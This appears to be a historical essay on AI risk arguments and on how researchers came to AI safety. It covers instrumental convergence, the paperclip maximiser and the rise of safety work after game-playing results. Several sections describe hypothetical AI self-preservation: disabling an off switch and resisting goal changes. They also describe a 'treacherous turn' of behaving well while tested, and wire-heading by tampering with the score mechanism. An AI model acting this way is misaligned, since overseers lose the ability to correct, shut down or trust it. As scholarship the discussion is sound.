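This reply succeeds partly because of how Bostrom defined intelligence. His definition is reasonable for his purpose, because skill at planning would make a machine powerful whether or not a philosopher would call it rational. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, another defence of the thesis, suggests "efficiency" as a better word than "intelligence". The thesis is also weaker than it may sound. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom's defence relies on the claim that someone *could* program a machine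 with stable, overwhelming final goals. That doesn't make such a machine likely. The argument still needs a reason to expect that the goals will be wrong in practice.

### Why goals come out slightly wrong

Stuart Russell, the textbook author, warned in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a delivery robot's objective might depend only on its arrival time, although the robot also controls its speed, its distance from pedestrians and the wear on its brakes. If passing within a centimetre of a pushchair saves a tenth of a second, the best plan by that objective includes doing so. Russell compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

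*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether it is obvious that optimisation pushes variables to extreme values, since some objectives only require them to have ordinary, plausible values. The danger is greatest when the objective rewards ever more of something, as most game scores do.

In a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell called this problem "value alignment" and said it was the most convincing argument for concern. He described a machine that is extremely good at optimising a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, when the function "isn't quite right". His example was a robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. Its designers had included feeding the children in the function but not sparing the cat, which seemed too obvious to mention.

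Hibbard and Yudkowsky had earlier argued over whether a machine could learn the goal instead. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then rewarding more intelligent machines when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that the recogniser might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as happiness, and that a superintelligence able to make such pictures out of molecules might then fill the galaxy with them.

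He supported this with a story about an army project, though he warned that it might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of forests with hidden tanks from those of empty forests. The network passed the researchers' tests but failed the army's. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

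Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. Yudkowsky quoted the reply in *Magical Categories* and answered that telling two pictures apart is trivial, and that the hard part is making the machine draw the line where its designers would. The network in the story failed to do this, although it could tell the two sets of photographs apart perfectly well.

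A machine could understand its designers' intentions perfectly and still pursue a different goal if that goal is the one in its code. This was Yudkowsky's answer to the objection that such an intelligent machine would know what its designers meant. The code determines what the machine tries to do, and designers don't hand it to the machine to check for mistakes.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, later strengthened the objection. According to Burden, he pointed out that understanding an operator's intentions is part of what people mean by intelligent behaviour. Engineers who couldn't get a system to follow intentions would have trouble making it useful at all, so the two skills may develop together. This makes a brilliant machine with a crude goal less likely but doesn't rule one out, because a system might follow intentions only in the kinds of situation its engineers had tested.

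Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should try to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and act where people's answers agreed, rather than follow a goal written in advance. He offered this as a design philosophy, not a blueprint, and it leaves open questions such as how much agreement is enough.

### Different goals, the same subgoals

A slightly wrong goal would be only a nuisance if people could switch the machine off and try again. Omohundro's chess robot was meant to show why they might not be able to. Suppose the robot expects to win ten games a day for the next 100 days, a total of 1,000, but its owner plans to switch it off after one day, when it will have won ten. If it can disable the switch in half a day, it loses five wins and gets the other 995. Disabling the switch therefore produces a higher score, even though nobody programmed the robot to fear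 death. The same reasoning applies to a robot that calculates digits of pi or one that only fetches coffee, an example from an article in Scientific American.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a similar one-sentence argument for each of the other subgoals. More resources would help the robot play better chess, so it should try to get them. Changing its goal would mean less chess, so it should resist the change. Copies of itself could play more games, and better algorithms could help it win more of them.

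Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody would say that adults have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because not doing it would get in the way of almost everything else they want.

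Bostrom also gave exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, if others would then trust it enough to make a deal. Knowledge and intelligence take resources to acquire and maintain, so an agent that doesn't need them may do without. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. An agent that has powerful rivals, or lacks technology that makes resources easy to gather, may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort. The thesis therefore applies most clearly to a machine that already has few equals.

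Omohundro had expected listeners to agree there was a problem and start looking for solutions. Instead, some stood up red in the face and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others said he was treating machines as people, or that the argument applied only to creatures that had evolved. These objections miss the point, because the argument depends only on there being a goal and means to achieve it. Omohundro thought it applied equally to companies and bacteria.

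Garfinkel makes the better objection that engineers don't choose designs at random. Most possible aeroplane designs leave at least one window open, because only one combination has them all closed, but engineers don't build those designs. Similarly, even if most possible goals lead an agent to resist shutdown, engineers may choose a design that doesn't. Burden replies that this depends on whether they notice the problem in time. Engineers will correct the design if early systems resist shutdown clumsily, but they may not get the chance if systems become good at hiding such behaviour before anyone has seen it. Designing an agent that accepts shutdown also turned out to be a difficult mathematical problem.

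### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's best-known example combines the premises in a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine has no grudge against anyone, but it works out that it could make more paperclips by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, since human bodies contain material it can use. It also works out that people would try to stop it if they found out, so it prevents them from interfering.

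Asking for only one million paperclips and a safe shutdown afterwards may not remove the danger, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has made a million. Suppose it is 99.9% sure after counting them, and a recount would make it 99.99% sure. The gain is tiny, but no other action would serve its goal better, so it counts again. It could also build more equipment to guard against faults in its memory, and then still more to check that equipment. It may eventually turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. Bostrom had made the same point in a 2012 footnote about a machine with the task of making just 32 paperclips.

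According to the footnote, the machine keeps recounting only if it gives up nothing it values by doing so. A designer could deduct points for the energy and materials it uses, or let it stop once it was 99% sure. Either might work for paperclips, and Burden accepts that repeated refinement could produce a safe version of the task. But the designer would still have to set the penalties correctly, and then do the same for tasks that people care about more, such as ending world hunger, which a machine could do by killing the hungry.

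Bostrom collected these arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much better than the best human brains in practically every field, and considered several ways one might arise, including AI and copying a human brain in detail into a computer. The first project to succeed might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it shape the world's future. He divided the possible safeguards into limits on what the machine can do, such as confinement, and ways of shaping its goals, and found weaknesses in both.

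Good behaviour during testing may prove little. In his earlier paper, Bostrom imagined a machine that calculates pi and promotes human welfare as long as this helps it get more digits. If it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. The book calls this a "treacherous turn". The argument is therefore difficult to test, because a dangerous machine and a safe one might behave identically until it was too late. A system's design can still provide some evidence, and by 2015 Russell had a real system to examine.

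### What Russell saw in DQN

DQN seemed to fit the argument well. People set its goal as a number, didn't explain what the number was for, and let a general learning procedure find a way to increase it. Russell told Quanta Magazine that it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, as written, could never change its goal of raising the score. But he also described how somebody could get a high score without playing well, by opening the Atari console and altering the part that produces the score. Researchers call this "wire-heading", after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button all day and ignored food.

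DQN couldn't tamper with the mechanism that supplied its score because its only actions were joystick commands. A similar agent that could act in the real world might be able to reach that mechanism. Its designers would then have to prove that it would never tamper with the mechanism, which Russell considered much harder than proving that its goal would stay the same. The agent would have no need to change its goal, because tampering would be an excellent way of achieving it.

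Omohundro (2008) had discussed the same problem in *The basic AI drives*, using his chess robot. The robot might count its wins in a register, a small piece of computer memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly and never play chess. But a false number is useless to a robot whose goal is to win actual games, so Omohundro expected almost all advanced systems to protect their measurements of success from corruption. DQN is more like the robot that maximises the register, since its training uses only the score it receives. But DQN raises its estimate for an action after experiencing what follows, so even with a robot arm, it would probably have to tamper with the console by accident before it learned to do so on purpose. A machine that could plan from an understanding of its own hardware could tamper deliberately the first time.

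Russell suggested borrowing methods from engineers who prove that air traffic control software will keep aircraft apart. They assume very cautious limits on how an aircraft can move, and the proof holds as long as real aircraft stay within them. Such limits are much harder to state for a program that rewrites itself in response to what it encounters in the world.

Russell didn't think DQN was close to being dangerous. It failed at games that required long plans because it had no way of representing an action such as "unlock the door", which a person would treat as a single step. He thought that if researchers solved this and one or two similar problems, he might see no major obstacle to human-level AI.

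The games themselves also limit the resemblance between game players and the paperclip machine. The rules of Go define winning completely, so a good Go program can ignore everything else. Ignoring everything but its goal would be a fault in a household robot. None of the games gave the program an off switch to disable or a reason to deceive its designers. So although DQN was an example of the kind of agent the argument is about, it provided little evidence of the predicted behaviour.

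### Would advanced AI maximise anything?

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that advanced AI will act to make some utility function as high as possible on average. Omohundro's reason for expecting this was that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Suppose a man prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If he pays $10 each time he moves to a city he prefers, three moves bring him back to where he started, $30 poorer. According to a theorem from economics, an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Competition in business or evolution tends to remove the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but Omohundro argued that a machine that can redesign itself would look for all of its weaknesses.

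Bostrom, who agreed with Omohundro about most of the danger, thought this claim was too strong. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent, and removing every inconsistency takes effort. The theorem also doesn't specify what the utility function is about. A chess program could have consistent preferences that concern only the current game, and it would then have no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off afterwards. The dangerous behaviour arises only if the agent's preferences extend to the wider world and some way into the future.

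Burden observes that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, don't obviously maximise a utility function. The writer Gwern Branwen gave a commercial reason to expect machines to be more single-minded. A program that pursues a goal, such as profit on the stock market, is likely to earn more than one that only gives advice, so companies will want to build it.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as many separate systems, each with a limited task and limited resources, rather than one agent with a goal for the whole world. He called this comprehensive AI services. One system might design a circuit, for example, while another tested it and a third wrote the manual. Together they could outperform people across a wide range of work, although no single system would have a goal beyond its own task. Drexler expected such services to arrive before general agents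 and recommended them as the safer course.

The researcher Richard Ngo replied that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts, so a general agent might be easier to train than a working collection of services. Burden adds that in deep learning, training one system on a whole task has tended to work better than assembling one from parts designed by people.

Game-playing systems provide evidence for both sides. DQN and AlphaGo Zero did better than predecessors that had relied more on human knowledge. But each trained network could play only one game, which people had chosen, so it looked more like one of Drexler's services than like a general agent.

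### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of progress

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who had blogged together, argued about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. They used the word "foom" for the idea that one system could improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could make an enormous difference, as he believed it had between chimpanzees and humans. Hanson gave more weight to accumulated knowledge and to specialised tools from many companies. He saw the human advantage over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from the ability to pass knowledge on.

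Yudkowsky considered the earlier AlphaGo results evidence for his side. Hanson answered in *How Different AGI Software* that a single innovation can sometimes make a large difference to one product, but that such innovations are rare and most of the value comes from many small ones. They returned to the dispute in October 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games.

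Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, made three points. DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a stronger player. One laboratory had pulled far ahead with a fairly simple system, although on Hanson's view it should have needed components from a whole market of companies. And computer Go had gone in about two years from programs that couldn't beat a professional to one far above any human. No program had redesigned itself to achieve this, so he concluded that very fast progress didn't require self-improvement.

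He conceded that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He also admitted that he hadn't foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such rapid progress. He thought this meant the truth was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

Hanson replied that their argument had been about whether one small system could outgrow the abilities of the whole world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He had never denied that a program could improve quickly at one task. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to them, but most practical software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he doubted that one more would change this. He thought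 better evidence would come from whether the systems with the broadest abilities turned out to be simple or complex inside.

On the narrower question, the result supports Yudkowsky. Many people would have expected centuries of human expertise to be a greater advantage than it was. But AlphaGo Zero could practise so much in three days only because a computer can simulate Go quickly and without error. A program learning medicine or business would often have to wait for real-world results. AlphaGo Zero also played only Go, so it provided little evidence about breadth, the part of the dispute Hanson had emphasised most.

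## What made individual researchers change their minds?

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing for nine years when AlphaGo Zero appeared, and neither changed his mind much because of it. The researchers who took up AI safety before 2018 are better evidence of whether games had an influence. If games drew them in, we would expect them to say so, and we would expect their concern to have begun after December 2013, when DeepMind first published its Atari results. Several of them have described how they came to the subject, and most credit an argument they had read or heard.

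### Blogs, arguments and a shared taxi

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supported the Singularity Institute, said in a 2018 conference talk, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, that recursive self-improvement had changed his mind. This was Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines, which Tallinn had read about in Yudkowsky's posts on *Overcoming Bias*. He checked the argument for bugs, as he would a computer program, and when he couldn't find one he gave the conclusion some probability.

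Tallinn had given a similar account seven years earlier, in a May 2011 interview with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published. He said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and that the AI developers he talked to weren't necessarily aware of it. DeepMind was then about a year old and had published nothing on Atari, so he wasn't adjusting his account to fit later events.

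Tallinn in turn influenced the philosopher Huw Price. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) described sharing a taxi in the summer of 2011 with Tallinn, who thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. By Tallinn's account, Price had heard the arguments many times, but began to take them seriously only when he met someone who believed them and had a reputation for being practical about software. Tallinn came to deliberately use his reputation to draw attention to arguments he thought were sound but that people would otherwise ignore. He and Price later helped to found a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge.

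Victoria Krakovna became convinced that AI safety mattered while she was a doctoral student in statistics and machine learning. In *Victoria Krakovna*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, she credits the rationality community, the network of people around LessWrong and similar sites. Her conviction led her to co-found the institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Progress in AI influenced her later, when she met AI researchers at the institute's events and heard about their latest work. This pushed her thesis towards machine learning, and after her doctorate she joined DeepMind's safety team.

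Victoria Krakovna formed her belief in the risk from AI as a student. Many years later, as a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, she estimated in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* that her view rested about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples. Experiments had come to matter a good deal to her, but they added to a belief she already held.

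### An afternoon with Hinton's course

David Krueger, now a prominent AI safety researcher, gives a technical result unrelated to games most of the credit for his choice of career. In late 2012 he was giving up on becoming a professional musician and considering graduate school in any of seven subjects, from physics to philosophy. He had signed up for about a dozen free online courses and settled on Geoffrey Hinton's course on neural networks.

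Krueger had heard of neural networks once before, in 2009, at a summer programme in neuroscience in Houston. A professor gave a five-minute talk on deep learning that fascinated him, but ended by repeating the conventional wisdom that such networks don't work. Hinton's course showed him that they did. Hinton's group in Toronto had just won the ImageNet competition with a network called AlexNet. A network that wrote text one character at a time impressed Krueger even more. The text rambled, but it contained invented words that looked like real ones.

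He had assumed that the kind of AI found in science fiction was at least a century away. Now he thought it might take a couple of decades. He had not known which subject to study, but within one afternoon he knew he had to join a deep learning group.

AlexNet labelled photographs and wasn't trained to take actions or earn rewards. It still had this effect because the course also explained why deep learning succeeded where other methods failed, and the explanation wasn't specific to photographs. A network can use a separate unit for each attribute instead of one for each combination of attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as "striped" or "has four legs", make about a million combinations, but 20 units can represent them all. Later layers can build on earlier ones, combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects. The network also learns which attributes to use, which is essential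 because nobody knew how to program the right ones by hand. If this explanation was correct, there was no obvious reason why the method would work only on pictures, and the text demonstration suggested that it would work more widely.

Krueger already feared AI before he took the course. In 2007, in his first weeks at college, an admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil had persuaded him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. He later began to worry that economic competition would drive people to replace themselves with machines, bit by bit. He also knew the arguments about superintelligence. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he recalls learning from the internet about people "basically outside the field of AI" who feared that a machine would take over the world and kill everyone. Because of AlexNet, he could no longer take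 comfort in thinking that all this was far off.

AlexNet seems to have worried Krueger because he already had the argument in mind. Other people could look at the same result without alarm. When Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, his new colleagues knew much more about deep learning than he did, but he found that most hadn't really thought about where it might lead.

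Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI largely out of concern about human extinction. He thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had supervised him as an intern, had done so a couple of years earlier. Evans took his doctorate at MIT and then worked on alignment at the Future of Humanity Institute. If Krueger is right about the timing, Evans made his decision before both AlexNet and the Atari results. Krueger could only count people whose motives he knew, but his ranking suggests how rare the choice was in 2012.

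### Russell, Legg and the time left

The first edition of Stuart Russell's AI textbook, in 1994, already contained a section called "What if we do succeed?" He told Quanta Magazine that he wrote it because people in AI didn't seem to be thinking about the question much, probably because success was too far away.

He was also familiar with programs that learn games. As a schoolboy in London he took a computing course at a nearby college and wrote a program that taught itself noughts and crosses, which used the college's computer for hours at a time.

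DQN surprised Russell all the same. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he said in 2015. The comparison rests partly on the mistaken belief that DQN had mastered each game within hours. But Russell had also reacted strongly to the first Atari results. Nelson (2014), in *Maybe it is time to fear the robots*, repeats Russell's remark to MIT Technology Review about DeepMind's December 2013 demonstration. Russell said people were "a bit shocked" because they hadn't expected this to be possible at that stage, and he thought it "gave a lot of people pause".

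That remark is the most direct testimony that the games affected more than a few AI researchers. Russell was well placed to know, and he made it within a year of the event. But he didn't name the researchers or say what they did after pausing, and the shock he described was about timing. Researchers who had expected such a program eventually could be startled to see it so soon without changing their view of whether it was dangerous.

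Game-playing systems can't have started Russell's concern about AI risk, because he spoke about it on a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 2013, four months before DeepMind's first Atari paper. Quanta likewise refers to his "longstanding concerns" and says that rapid advances in AI, of which it features DQN most prominently, had made them more urgent.

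Shane Legg was worried about the safety of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, he listed it among his interests, along with cognitive bias in financial markets. The interview is undated, but Legg held a research fellowship in finance after finishing his doctorate in 2008, so it probably dates from about then.

Firmer evidence comes from June 2011, when Legg replied to emailed questions about the dangers of AI. He called it his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said the chance that badly designed AI would lead to human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

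Legg was asked what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He described a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding from one game to another. At that point, he said, "I think we'll be getting close". Two and a half years later his company published DQN, which learned several games but could not transfer anything between them.

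Legg had therefore decided, before his company succeeded at games, that such success would indicate how much time was left. He also wrote that the serious study of the risk would "remain fringe" until progress led other people to expect human-level AI in their own lifetimes. He had a commercial interest in people believing that progress was possible, but he made this forecast before AI safety grew, so he can hardly have made it to explain that growth.

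### New work for people who were already worried

The games play their largest role in Jan Leike's account. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he says he became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012, when he was a master's student working on software verification and reading online while trying to choose a career. He went to Australia for a doctorate with Marcus Hutter, who had also supervised Legg.

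Leike studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then searches all possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the best expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs at once. Leike chose it because in 2012 it wasn't clear what a real AGI would look like, and he wanted results that wouldn't depend on the design.

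Then DeepMind published DQN in *Nature*, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Leike says it became "pretty clear" to him that deep reinforcement learning was promising, but his theoretical tools weren't much use on it. When a program keeps its estimates in a table, mathematicians can prove that it will learn and sometimes how long it will take. Once a formula or a network replaces the table, those guarantees disappear, and there are examples with only two situations in which learning fails completely. DQN worked anyway. Leike could either try to develop a theory that many clever people had failed to find or run experiments on existing agents. He chose the experiments and joined DeepMind.

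He had told the story differently a year or two before. When Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked him, in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, what had changed his mind about theory, he said "a number of things", and mentioned that few people were doing experimental work on safety and that it seemed easier. He didn't mention DQN or AlphaGo as a reason. He also said that after his doctorate he spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute because he wanted to concentrate on theory. He finished the doctorate in 2016, so he still favoured theory more than a year after the *Nature* paper.

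Both accounts can be true. Nobody could experiment on the safety of capable learning agents until such agents existed. By 2016 they did, and hardly anyone was studying their safety. But the change was probably slower and had more causes than the 2019 version suggests.

Dario Amodei, who led safety research at OpenAI, came from physics and had wanted to understand intelligence by studying the brain. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that by the time he had finished his doctorate and a short research post, AI "was really working" in a way it hadn't when he started. Building parts of an intelligent system began to look to him like a better way to understand intelligence than "studying the messiness of the brain". This is why he went into AI, but he gave other reasons for working on safety.

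Amodei thought that a simple game-playing program, a cleaning robot and an AGI could all make the same basic mistakes. Any of them might have the wrong objective and do something unpredictable as a result. He compared the problem of reliability to that of self-driving cars, which by his rough figures had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade but needed to be 99.999% safe. An AGI would have to cope with a much wider range of situations than a car. He disagreed with people at MIRI who considered disaster the likely outcome, and thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. But he considered the work worth doing in case it didn't.

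None of this depends on a program having mastered a game. In the interview, Amodei discusses games as tools for experiments. OpenAI had built a system called Universe, which connected programs to thousands of browser games, and he hoped to train an agent on one racing game and see how it went wrong in another.

In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019), Tallinn describes someone at DeepMind, the laboratory that produced DQN and AlphaGo, who changed his mind about how soon AGI might arrive. According to Tallinn, the man used to feel that AGI was at least 300 years away because his tools were so slow. He typically waited a week for the results of an experiment, which allowed about 50 experiments a year. By 2019 he no longer held that view. The story is second-hand, and Tallinn told it to support a point about the importance of computing power, which may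 have affected his emphasis.

### Comparing the dates

The table shows each researcher's earliest sign of concern that can be dated, and any change that the researcher or an interviewer linked to the game results. DeepMind published its first Atari paper in December 2013 and the *Nature* paper in February 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016.

| Person | Earliest dated sign of concern | Change linked to game results |
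|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 1994, section in his textbook | Greater urgency |
| Owain Evans | About 2010, according to Krueger | None mentioned |
| Jaan Tallinn | May 2011, GiveWell interview | None mentioned |
| Shane Legg | June 2011, emailed answers | None mentioned, but he had named games as a milestone |
| Jan Leike | About 2012, from memory | Moved from theory to experiments |
| Paul Christiano | November 2012, Singularity Institute workshop | None mentioned |
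| David Krueger | Late 2012, from memory | None mentioned; he credits AlexNet |
| Victoria Krakovna | 2014, co-founding of the Future of Life Institute | None mentioned |
| Dario Amodei | 2016, paper on safety problems | None mentioned |

Christiano is included only because of the dates. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records that the funder consulted him about advanced AI while he was still a doctoral student in theoretical computer science.

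Seven of the nine researchers were concerned before there were any Atari results. Krakovna and Amodei may have become concerned afterwards, but neither gives the games as a reason. This evidence therefore counts against the claim that game-playing programs first persuaded people that AI was dangerous.

There is more support for the weaker claim that the games led people who already accepted the argument to act on it sooner or differently. Someone who expects a danger in 100 years can reasonably leave it to the next generation, but if they come to expect it in 20 years, it falls within their own career. Krueger's expectations changed in this way, although because of AlexNet rather than a game. Russell came to see the problem as more urgent, and Leike changed his methods and his employer. A field can grow a great deal this way without persuading any sceptics, because it gains a full-time researcher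 each time a sympathetic student decides that the matter can't wait.

Some people who were already worried about AI also helped bring about the game results. Legg was worried before he co-founded DeepMind, which built DQN. Tallinn was worried too, and he became a DeepMind investor and director, according to the biography in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020*. Because of this overlap, AI safety and game-playing research would probably have grown up together to some extent even if no one had found a game result alarming.

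### Memory and selection

Most of these accounts are recollections, and even a careful one can get the order of events wrong. In the first part of a memoir he published in 2026, Krueger implied that Russell began speaking publicly about the risk after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. He corrected this in the second part, having found that Russell was already doing so at the 2013 panel. The error was only about a year, but it placed Russell after the first Atari paper instead of before it. An error of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in the undated or remembered cases, such as those of Evans and Leike.

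People may also misjudge their own reasons. Being persuaded by an argument sounds more respectable than being persuaded by a video of Breakout, and several of these interviews were for organisations whose audiences admire arguments. Statements made before the results are more reliable evidence. Tallinn's interview and Legg's answers are both from 2011, so hindsight about DQN can't have influenced them.

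The choice of interviewees is a bigger difficulty. The founders of a field had to be interested in it early, so their accounts will nearly always show concern that came before the game results. The people AlphaGo might have influenced most were students in 2016, and few of them have told their stories. The first few dozen researchers may well have joined because of arguments, and many of the next hundred because of game results.

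Larger collections of interviews don't necessarily solve this. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with people chosen partly for their variety of opinion and background, but also for being senior and easy to find. All of them were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available. Such a sample also omits people who watched AlphaGo win, wondered whether to worry and decided not to. If there were ten of them for every person who joined the field, the games were not very persuasive, even if those who joined remember the match vividly.

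A fairer test would be to ask everyone who took a first job or doctoral place in AI safety between 2014 and 2019 when they first thought the danger was real and, as a separate question, when they decided to work on it. Their answers could then be checked against old emails and application letters. Applicants usually have to explain why they want a place, so many of the letters would contain a reason written down at the time.

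## How did AI researchers respond when the worry became public?

Most AI researchers never went into safety work, and before 2013 few of them had to say in public what they thought of it. By the end of 2014, the risk from superintelligent machines was a topic in newspapers and bestselling books, and journalists wanted AI researchers' opinions. Many leading researchers dismissed the worry. Two years later, a common, milder reaction was that the problem might be real but somebody else could work on it.

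### From a conference panel to the bestseller lists

When Stuart Russell raised the subject in August 2013, he was speaking to his own profession, on a panel at a specialist conference in Beijing. He reached a far larger audience in April 2014 through an article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* started from the science fiction film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last. They wrote that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just reply "call us when you get here" and leave the lights on.

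Hawking, Tegmark and Russell complained in an article that almost nobody outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. All three advised one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014), and Tegmark had co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. The article was therefore partly an appeal from the young field's own backers. Russell was the only AI researcher among its writers.

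This early public warning listed self-driving cars, Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri as evidence of rapid progress. It left out DQN, which DeepMind had demonstrated on Atari games four months earlier, so its argument did not depend on those results, whatever effect they had on specialists.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that July. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge, with endorsements from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. In October Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". David Krueger, by then studying deep learning in Montreal, recalls that nearly all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. Many dismissed the book as philosophy. He still thinks it did some good, because people who would happily have ignored the subject felt they had to defend themselves.

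Some critics did engage with the argument. One philosopher replied to Bostrom that progress in AI would itself produce the solution to the control problem, so slowing progress would only delay the solution. Engineering often works that way, but Bostrom worried that a capable machine might come before the means of controlling it, and the philosopher assumed that it would not.

Russell's support didn't help much in deep learning, Krueger's part of the field, though it should have made the worry harder to treat as an outsider's. Deep learning researchers wrote him off as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", their name for the approaches that came before machine learning.

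### Overpopulation on Mars

The sceptics' best-known line came from Andrew Ng, who had served on the 2009 AAAI panel and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015. He said that worrying about AI turning evil was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also distinguished intelligence from sentience. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that computers were becoming more intelligent, but that most people he talked to didn't think the field was on the path to consciousness.

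Two writers had already answered both points in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI to arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. They still wanted work to begin, as with climate change, because they thought making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination. They feared that a machine would wipe out humanity as a side effect of doing something else, which requires no consciousness, and not that it would "wake up" and turn on people.

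Ng's conclusion, then, doesn't follow from a distant date alone. If the machine is 40 years away and the safety work takes 30, researchers can wait ten years at most. In Russell's later version of the comparison, humanity is already preparing to move to Mars and nobody has considered what people will breathe there.

A better objection in Ng's remark is that nobody can do much about a city's overcrowding before knowing what the city will look like. Jan Leike's doctoral work gives this some support, since it was on theory that turned out to be of little use on deep learning systems. Early work can be wasted, but the only way to find out whether most of it would be was to try.

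Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, argued that intelligent machines would not want power unless somebody built in the urge. Humans want to dominate, he said, because they evolved as social animals. In a public discussion on Facebook in 2019, Russell replied with the example of a coffee-fetching robot that has a button for disabling anyone who might switch it off. The robot does better at its task if it presses the button, so, like Steve Omohundro's chess robot, it needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off.

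LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He therefore agreed that doing so would be dangerous, but he and Russell still disagreed about the safeguards. LeCun trusted engineers to add the right ones and repair any that failed. Russell thought getting them right was the hard part because designers can overlook things that matter, as the designers of his hypothetical cat-cooking robot did when they forgot about the cat.

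The two camps never converged. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy classified the doubters, compared them with other scientific sceptics and suggested ways to reduce their number. The comparison is hard to accept for the 2010s, because people who doubted climate change were disputing measurements, and neither Ng nor Russell had a dangerous machine to measure.

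### Puerto Rico and the open letter

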